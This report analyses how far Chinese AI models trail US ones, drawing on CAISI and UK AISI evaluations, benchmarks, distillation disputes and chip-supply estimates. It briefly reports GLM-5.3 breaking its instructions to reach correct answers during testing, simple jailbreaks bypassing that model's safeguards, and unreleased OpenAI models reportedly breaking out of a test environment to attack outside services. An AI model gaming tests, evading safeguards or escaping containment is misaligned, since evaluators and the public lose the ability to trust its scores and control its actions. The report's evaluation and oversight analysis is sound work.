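Similarly, DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whereas CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5. CAISI had fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. V4 Pro did poorly on PortBench and on a largely private set of abstract reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

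But V4 Pro also did poorly on a public benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, where it scored 32% against 71% for GPT-5.5. Leaked questions therefore cannot be the full explanation. Even an honest developer chooses which results to publish and will tend to publish the good ones.

Unpublished tests have drawbacks too. Outsiders can't check whether PortBench is a fair test of programming, although CAISI said in May 2026 that it planned to publish a detailed description. The tasks are also not equally protected from all developers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the US models through cloud services, so the tasks had to leave its machines. There is no sign that a US company has trained on them, but a Chinese developer disputing the results could fairly raise the issue.

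Cheating is a different problem, because a model can find a shortcut during the test even if it has never seen the questions. The testing company Irregular examined GLM-5.3, the successor that Zhipu released in August 2026 and the model that worried the House committees. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found the model had broken its instructions on the way to correct answers. These violations occurred in different evaluations from the ones in which GLM-5.3 completed multistage attacks, so they do not invalidate those successes, but testers have to read the record of what a model did before trusting its score.

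### Getting a model's best performance

Contamination and cheating make a model look better than it is, while weak elicitation makes it look worse. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to get a model's best performance. Weak elicitation is dangerous when assessing a rival because it falsely reassures analysts.

Small details of a test, such as the prompt, can change a model's score a lot. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. If GLM-5.2's 97.8 on SMT 2025 had fallen to 90, its score in the hand calculation would have dropped by about 280 points, nearly as much as it trails Mythos Preview on PortBench. The prompt mostly sets the answer's format, so some of the drop without it may not reflect weaker mathematical ability.

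For longer tasks, a model also needs an agent scaffold, the program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold on most of these tasks. That keeps the comparison even, but a developer may have trained its model to work with a different scaffold. CAISI acknowledges its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', and thinks the scaffold, instructions and budget are the likely reasons.

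The budget limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can process on a task. An agent rereads its history every time it acts, so it reads far more than it writes. CAISI therefore gives full weight to each token the model writes, 23% to each new token it reads, and a further 2% each time it reads any token, new or repeated. A model that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and reads 20 million in total has used 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens. The limit was 1 million for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified.

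Giving each model the same token budget makes the comparison fair but doesn't reflect real use. A military hacking unit would not stop at a million tokens if another ten million might get it into a network. The same number of tokens can also cost more on one model than on another. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Someone with a fixed sum to spend could therefore often give the Chinese model more attempts, but CAISI's published scores do not show how much each model would improve with more attempts.

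Further training has the largest effect. Zhipu states in its description of *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stage after a model's first long training run. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the new model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Zhipu's own testing. Government testers had measured no more than 24% for GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its own tests in October, also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

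CAISI's July result was a sound measurement of GLM-5.2 as released, but a poor guide to what Zhipu could get out of the same base model two months later. Zhipu said that the cyber ability had grown faster than it expected, so even the developer might not have forecast this well in June. An intelligence agency that wanted to know how capable a released model could become with more training would have to do that training itself, which takes chips and skilled staff.

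### The joint test of Kimi K3

Tests by a second government help check all these choices. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on AISI's own set of narrow cyber tasks. CAISI had matched GLM-5.2 with the same US model using different tasks, so the result is less likely to be a fluke of one test set.

The two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published a preliminary assessment on 23 July and updated it in August (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They wrote that the way Moonshot hosted K3 had limited them to a selection of cyber tests, which gives some idea of what testers lose when they can't download a model.

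| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The US score of 76% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives the exact values in the institutes' charts. The system-level safeguards on the US models were off, as in the GLM-5.2 assessment.

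The row on full exploits is the most informative because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so a model can score 32% without producing an attack that takes control of the target. K3 improved on GLM-5.2 in the earlier stages but failed at the last stage in all 41 tasks, while the leading US models succeeded in about 20. For an attacker who needs a complete exploit, the percentages understate this gap, since they might suggest that K3 had somewhat under half the ability of the US models.

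K3 looks more capable in the simulated attack, which takes place on an imitation corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The two best US models completed it in six and seven of ten. One success in ten attempts shows that K3 can complete the attack, but it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

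UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately included a route to the target. Step 17 is also less than halfway in terms of effort because, as TechInformed notes, the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge.

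The institutes also placed K3 on CAISI's ability scale for cyber using only ExploitBench, so K3's margin of error is wider than other models'. Results on the same benchmark can also vary with the set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the institutes' assessment but 21.4% (with a stated margin of error of 0.9 points) in the one CAISI had published six days earlier. The most likely reason is a change in the settings. This difference of about three points doesn't affect the comparison with the US models, but it is over a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

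The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is so weak at exploits even though its developer, Moonshot, compared it with the best models in the world. The White House has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced cyber requests, so a developer copying its models would collect plenty of good answers about programming but very few about exploits. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it doesn't apply to Chinese models in general. GLM-5.2 compared better with US models in cyber than it did overall. It matched Opus 4.6 in cyber, but its overall match was GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier.

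The joint assessment covered only cyber, so it could not confirm or refute Moonshot's wider claim that K3 was comparable to the best US models. CAISI has not published a general assessment of K3.

### The assessments since 2025

CAISI's tests of Chinese models have become a series, and the overlaps between them allow some comparison over time.

| Published | Model | What CAISI tested | Main finding |
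|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | Performance, cost, security, adoption | Behind US models on all four |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, censorship | Best Chinese model so far, but a modest advance |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics, cost | Best Chinese model so far, similar to GPT-5 |
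| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, security, safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Cyber | Above GLM-5.2, far below the leading US models |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

In the first assessment, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than US models. Seven months later, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was usually cheaper to run than the US model closest to it in ability.

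Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was the best Chinese model at the time, but CAISI found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Both scored 40% on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On the SMT mathematics test, K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%, so the contrast between exam questions and practical tasks was already visible. CAISI also measured censorship and found that K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when testers asked questions in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

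Four of the assessments include SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI recorded scores of 25% for DeepSeek's original R1, 55% for V3.1 and 56% for K2 Thinking, and later 74% for V4 Pro and 75% for GLM-5.2. The rise is large even if contamination or changes in the testing account for part of it. On OTIS-AIME, a mathematics test, scores rose from 58% for R1 to 99% for GLM-5.2, so the test can now only rule out that a model is bad at mathematics. As models approach the maximum score on existing benchmarks, CAISI has to add harder ones, and comparisons over time depend more on the statistical method that links the benchmarks.

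The latest assessment in the series, of GLM-5.3, appeared on 17 September 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported on the same model for Anthropic, which competes with its developer, Zhipu. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts.

CAISI generally publishes its assessment about a month after a model comes out, which is quick for a government. But Zhipu released GLM-5.3 only four weeks after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2. For most of the summer, the newest published government assessment of a Zhipu model covered one that the company had replaced or was about to replace.

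The series may be slowing down. The government has renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, described a tiny body that had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director, and that had stopped publishing its research. In early December the newest model assessment on the centre's list of updates at NIST was still the one of GLM-5.3. Testing may be continuing in private, since the centre's remit, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes working with the intelligence community on evaluations, whose results need not be public.

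None of CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models includes a test of AI research. PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified come closest, because an automated researcher would have to write and repair a lot of code. But they give a model a defined task and a way to check the answer, and do not measure whether it can choose an experiment worth running. Zhipu has gone a little further than CAISI by reporting its own run of PostTrainBench, a test of AI research ability, for GLM-5.3.

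## From test scores to a gap in months

An ability score of 800 means little to a president, so analysts convert scores into time. They find the earliest US model that did at least as well on the same tests and subtract its release date from the Chinese model's. Overall, CAISI matched GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, to GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. The gap was 187 days, or just over six months. In cyber, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, which gives a gap of 131 days, or a little over four months.

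Both figures are correct, so a gap quoted without a skill attached is incomplete.

The gap also depends on which matching US model we count from. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* put GLM-5.2's cyber capability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google released its model ten weeks after GPT-5.2, so the gap could be anything from just under four months to just over six. It is just over six under the usual rule of counting from the earliest match. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, one of Irregular's test sets, and all three US models did better. On that test, subtracting release dates gives only a minimum gap, because the matching US model must be older than GPT-5.2.

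CAISI also fits a straight trend line to each country's frontier models since OpenAI's o1, counting a model as frontier only if it beat every earlier model from the same country. The horizontal distance between the two lines is another estimate of the gap. This estimate depends less on any single release, but it assumes steady progress and would be slow to show that one country had sped up.

### Why published estimates run from three months to eight

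Several organisations have done this calculation with different tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The research group Epoch AI gives separate figures for cyber and overall capability in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of the tasks that models can complete. IFP based its figure on historical trends. The British government's estimate comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

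| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models since January, overall | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| IFP | August 2026 | Chinese and open-weight models, past trend | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
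| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 3 months |

These figures vary partly because they cover different models at different times, but estimates for a single model vary nearly as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models on another Artificial Analysis index, matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Matching US model | Released | Gap |
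|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI cyber tests; UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI tests, all domains | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| UK AISI's simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

Estimates of the gap differ even more for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index matched that of a US model released 2.2 months earlier, but CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 implies a gap of about 8.5 months.

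*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4–6 months behind on the nine public ones and 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones. One likely cause of the difference is contamination, where models have trained on the public test questions. Private benchmarks may also happen to test harder skills. An analyst who wants to know how a model will handle unfamiliar work should give the private results more weight.

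The size of the gap also depends on the dates chosen. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it would be 52 days if counted from the model's launch on 23 October. A gap measured to the present grows by one day every day until someone in China releases a better model, and then it drops. UK AISI measures from release to release, so its estimate of four to seven months should be compared with Raschka's 64 days, not his 93.

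The result also depends on which US models count. Raschka counts only publicly available ones, which leaves out models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, offered to a limited group in April 2026. If restricted models counted, some Chinese models would be matched to earlier US models, and their gaps would be longer.

Most of these studies compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but so far that has made little difference. In Epoch AI's data from the spring, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December, was 175 days behind the closed frontier at release. If China's best developers stopped publishing weights, however, the figures for open models would no longer represent China's best models.

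### Small differences in score, large differences in months

US developers do not improve their models at a steady rate, so the same difference in score can represent very different amounts of time. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 at 149.7 in November. Five days after GPT-5.1, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5.

Zhipu's GLM-5.1 came out in April 2026 and scored 149.94, which GPT-5 had narrowly beaten eight months earlier. With a tenth of a point more, GLM-5.1 would have passed GPT-5. The US model used as its match could then have been as late as Gemini 3 Pro, making the gap less than five months. Epoch AI's margin of error for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, so a difference of a tenth of a point is meaningless. A careful analyst would report a range of months, which would be wide for periods when the top US score had barely risen.

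Mozilla's estimate shows how to go the other way, from months back to capability. It rests on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind can do tasks shorter by a factor of

> 2^(L / D)

Mozilla found that the length of tasks closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the best closed model can manage tasks 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long as a model 4.4 months behind it can. When the best model can manage 12-hour tasks, the other can manage tasks of about seven hours. This gap doesn't matter for jobs that take an afternoon, because both models can do them.

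Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This estimate extends two fitted curves a long way, and Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, notes that the gap resets with every round of releases.

### UK AISI's study of open-weight models

UK AISI's study is the most detailed public attempt by a government to measure the gap in one field. It used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. They ranged from puzzles suited to a data analyst with no security training to work suited to someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. It matched the same models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed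 20 times as many tokens, so the token limit probably did not produce the result.

The gap was longer in the simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, finishing about where Opus 4.5 had. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. The cause matters for forecasting because a developer might fix poor planning with more training on long tasks of any kind, which would help with research as well as hacking. AISI treats these attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks but many narrow tasks.

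AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. On tasks that DeepSeek's model sometimes completes, a gap measured at equal tokens therefore overstates the disadvantage of an attacker who uses it. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

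The evidence for a cyber gap of roughly four to seven months during 2026 is stronger than the evidence that the gap is shrinking or growing. The finding that drew the most attention was an apparent rapid narrowing, from six to ten months in AISI's unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 to four to seven months now. But the new figure is based on only two models, and other measurements do not show a steady decline. Epoch AI put the overall gap at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Its October 2026 figure for cyber, six to seven months, is at the top of AISI's range.

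### Checking a forecast about Mythos

A gap can also be used as a forecast. If Chinese models trail by eight months, a US model released in April should have a Chinese equal in December. In August 2026, IFP used similar reasoning to estimate that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model with Mythos's capabilities by the end of the year, which left the United States about four months to prepare. UK AISI had been more cautious, warning that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the big jumps in cyber capability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

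In building exploits, the Chinese model arrived sooner than IFP expected, and the four months shrank to a few weeks. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and on 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Zhipu reported an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 about three points below the score CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. In October, Epoch AI reported that, in tests, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases in a row, at roughly $1,000 each.

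Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months fits less neatly. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from the estimate's publication gives March or April, about when Anthropic announced the model. If the release date is the right starting point, GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview on the wider set of cyber tests, even if it could match Mythos Preview at exploits.

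The forecast is probably right about general capability, but this is harder to check. CAISI tested GLM-5.3 only on cyber, so there is no comparison with Mythos Preview on PortBench. The best evidence is that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, on Raschka's index, a model that Anthropic released in September, five months after Mythos Preview. Published weights do not show that Chinese organisations can deploy such models "widely", because that also depends on their chips.

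IFP therefore got the deadline right, even though the lag it used was too long for the skill it cared about most. Anyone who had planned defences around an eight-month lag would have been about three months late.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Release dates record when a company chose to publish, which can be long after it had the ability. Suppose a US developer holds its model for u months before release and a Chinese developer holds an equally good one for c months. The gap between the dates on which they first had the ability is then

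> gap in release dates + u − c

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so u was at least nearly four months. If a Chinese developer had released an equal model three months after o3's release, having held it for one month, the real gap would have been about six months, twice the published gap.

US companies seem to be waiting longer to release their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. IFP says that unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked outside services, so OpenAI had capable models that its customers could not use. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some US developers had slowed their releases over security risks while Chinese developers had not.

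The visible delays in China are shorter. Zhipu at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, and Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing its weights. A company that is behind and needs customers has good reason to release quickly, so the real gap is probably somewhat longer than the published one for commercial developers. This reasoning does not apply to a model built for the Chinese state.

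A developer can also weaken a model before releasing it. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%. Moonshot must therefore have had a version of the model that scored 90.5%.

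CAISI's scale uses odds, so the difference between 90.5% (about 9.5 to 1) and 81% (about 4.3 to 1) is roughly 140 points. That is more than Mythos Preview's lead over GLM-5.2 on FrontierScience. Testing the public version would accurately measure what attackers can download but underestimate what Moonshot can build. The cut may not last, since anyone with suitable data could train the missing skill back into an open-weight model.

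Moonshot disclosed what it had done, but a developer that wanted to look less capable could do the same thing without disclosing it. The main clue would be a low score in one field alongside high scores in related fields. This would be ambiguous, because distillation could produce the same pattern, as it may have in Kimi K3.

### What distillation says about a developer

Distillation raises the opposite worry, that a released model makes its developer look better at research than it is. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling US models in violation of the owners' terms.

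The evidence comes mostly from the US side. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote in November that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs. It added that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Account records are good evidence that somebody collected the outputs, but weaker evidence of how much the outputs improved a particular model, which only the developer can measure directly.

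Outsiders sometimes infer distillation from a model's behaviour. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a data analysis company, suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond to Axios. Models can also give similar answers because they were trained on the same public data, which now contains a lot of text written by US models.

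DeepSeek has used that argument to defend itself. Its researchers told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that its base model, which was trained on web data, would have taken in some AI-written text. Their reply covers only R1, not the later models that US agencies complain about.

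If Graphistry was right about GLM-5.2, the copying was far from complete. CAISI's scores allow a comparison with the two supposed teachers.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting whole programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

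GLM-5.2 matched one of them on exam questions but was far behind both on long practical tasks. A student model trained on finished answers might well show this pattern, but so might a model trained independently with less compute.

GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that distillation isn't the whole explanation. Its big advance was in building exploits, where Zhipu had few good answers from US models to copy. Axios reports that Zhipu trained the model by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The underlying model may still have benefited from US models' outputs, but Zhipu's researchers had to build the practice tasks and make the training work.

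How much distillation matters depends on the question. A network defender can ignore it, because a distilled model is as useful to an attacker as any other model with the same ability. It matters for forecasting next year's gap, since a company that relies on copying can follow closely but will find it hard to overtake. It matters most for assessing automated AI research, because copied answers carry little information about which experiments the original developer tried and abandoned. A six-month gap achieved by copying is therefore poor evidence that a developer is six months from automating research. But copying does not show that the developer is incapable of research, and a company with good researchers may copy to save money.

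### Objections to counting in months

Some analysts think that even an accurate gap is the wrong thing to measure. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has argued for judging what Chinese models can do in absolute terms. The danger can grow even if the gap stays the same. IFP estimates that AI cyber capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, if China stayed six months behind, its best model would always have a bit under half the capability of the leading US model, but would become more than five times as capable over a year. The House committee gives an example of the harm a trailing model can do. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, though DeepSeek's models were not the most capable in cyber even within China.

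This objection seems right for defenders, and UK AISI and CAISI partly address it by reporting what a model can do, such as completing an attack on a small company's network. The objection is less convincing for decisions about export controls or the pace of US development, which depend on relative position.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, would instead measure how widely a technology spreads. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread general-purpose technologies throughout their economies, not always those that invented the most. In his account, the United States overtook Britain largely because it trained many ordinary engineers who could use machine tools in many industries, even though Germany had better chemists. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading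 technology than at inventing it, so rankings based on innovation overstate its power.

On this view, a six-month gap between the best models matters much less than how many firms use AI well. Mozilla's price figures and the wide use of Chinese models in the United States would deserve more attention than the top benchmark scores. But Ding's cases unfolded over decades, and in each the benefits came from use across many industries. Automated AI research could break this pattern, because a single company could use it internally to build better AI without the technology spreading. Whether to focus on the frontier or, like Ding, on how widely AI is used therefore depends on how likely this seems.

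Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, questions whether China and the United States are in the same race. He argues that China has other aims, above all putting AI to practical use in industry. The government's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan fits his account. It sets a target of 70% adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and contains much less about building the most powerful model. The House committee's evidence suggests a further aim, winning foreign markets. The committee quotes a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who recommended "low-cost technology exports" that tie customers in.

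The companies' aims sometimes differ from the state's. DeepSeek has said since its founding that it wants to build artificial general intelligence, and Moonshot compares its models with the best American ones. But Chan's argument changes how an analyst should interpret the gap. If Chinese developers are six months behind because they lack chips or ideas, the gap reflects limits on what they can do. If they are behind partly because the government has directed money and talent elsewhere, a change of policy in Beijing could close the gap quickly, and analysts would get no warning from testing released models.

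## Estimating China's chips and computing power

If chips are what hold Chinese developers back, a count of China's chips should help to show it. Outsiders have to build that count from parts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter's attempt at it, includes the hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate of its own. The sum itself is simple:

> chips in China = made in China + legal imports + smuggled − retired
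>
> computing power available = chips in China + chips rented abroad, each multiplied by its performance

The multiplication matters because AI chips differ widely in speed. Analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a 2022 Nvidia chip. They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast and imprecise but good enough for AI, by the H100's. The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within US export limits, has about 15% of the H100's speed, so a million H20s count as 150,000 H100-equivalents. This measure understates the H20's usefulness for answering customers' questions, because the chip's fast memory also helps with that work.

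### Chips made in China

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, a contract manufacturer, makes processors for them. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 of the 910B and its successor, the 910C. US officials expected no more than about 200,000 advanced chips to be made in 2025. The 910C is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H100.

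Analysts can check such figures against factory output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Suppose SMIC gave 5% of the 2025 capacity to Ascend chips and got 30 working dies (the individual pieces of processor) from each wafer. A year's output would be 45,000 × 12 × 0.05 × 30 = 810,000 dies, or about 405,000 Ascend 910C chips, since each contains two dies. With a 20% share, it would be about 1.6 million chips. Outsiders have to guess both the share and the number of working dies per wafer, so this method mostly gives a high upper limit. SemiAnalysis calculated that the whole capacity could produce tens of millions of dies a year.

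Memory is the tighter limit. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and Huawei's 910C needs eight. In September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that 13 million stacks had entered China, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. That is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Counting memory stacks is a better method because few companies make them and their sales leave records. But 1.6 million is the most that Huawei could build from that stock, not its output in any year, and other Chinese chip designers need memory too.

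Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even counting chips that use Chinese-made, stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

Even with a correct count, analysts would know little about how well the chips work together. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's plausibility as an open question, which seems right because the figure comes from the company itself. If the claim is true, Chinese chips, though scarce, can be used for large training runs.

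### Legal imports

Legal sales are easier to count because Nvidia reports its revenue and customs offices record shipments. Roughly one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them H20s and H800s, which Nvidia had weakened for export. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts those purchases into about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

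The US lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. A forecast based only on US rules would have overestimated Chinese purchases for the rest of that year.

The 2026 figure is less certain. US controls loosened again on paper, and in April Epoch AI could not yet tell how that would affect legal shipments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 is as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so those exports would more than double the computing power China had at the end of 2025. They are hypothetical, however, and should not be counted as delivered chips in the estimate.

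Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Without the H20s, the total is roughly a million.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's stock at the median estimate and more than half at the top of the range.

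Epoch AI reached its estimate by two routes. On the export side, it listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total. In one, the Justice Department accuses several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of it in China. The other case, drawn from company records, involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and the missing 50,000 may have gone to China or somewhere else. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

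Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators and journalists detect 25% of smuggled chips, 100,000 detected chips imply a total of 400,000. The total would be 1 million at a detection rate of 10%, and 125,000 at 80%. Epoch AI used a median rate of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion, and acknowledges that the evidence cannot establish the true rate.

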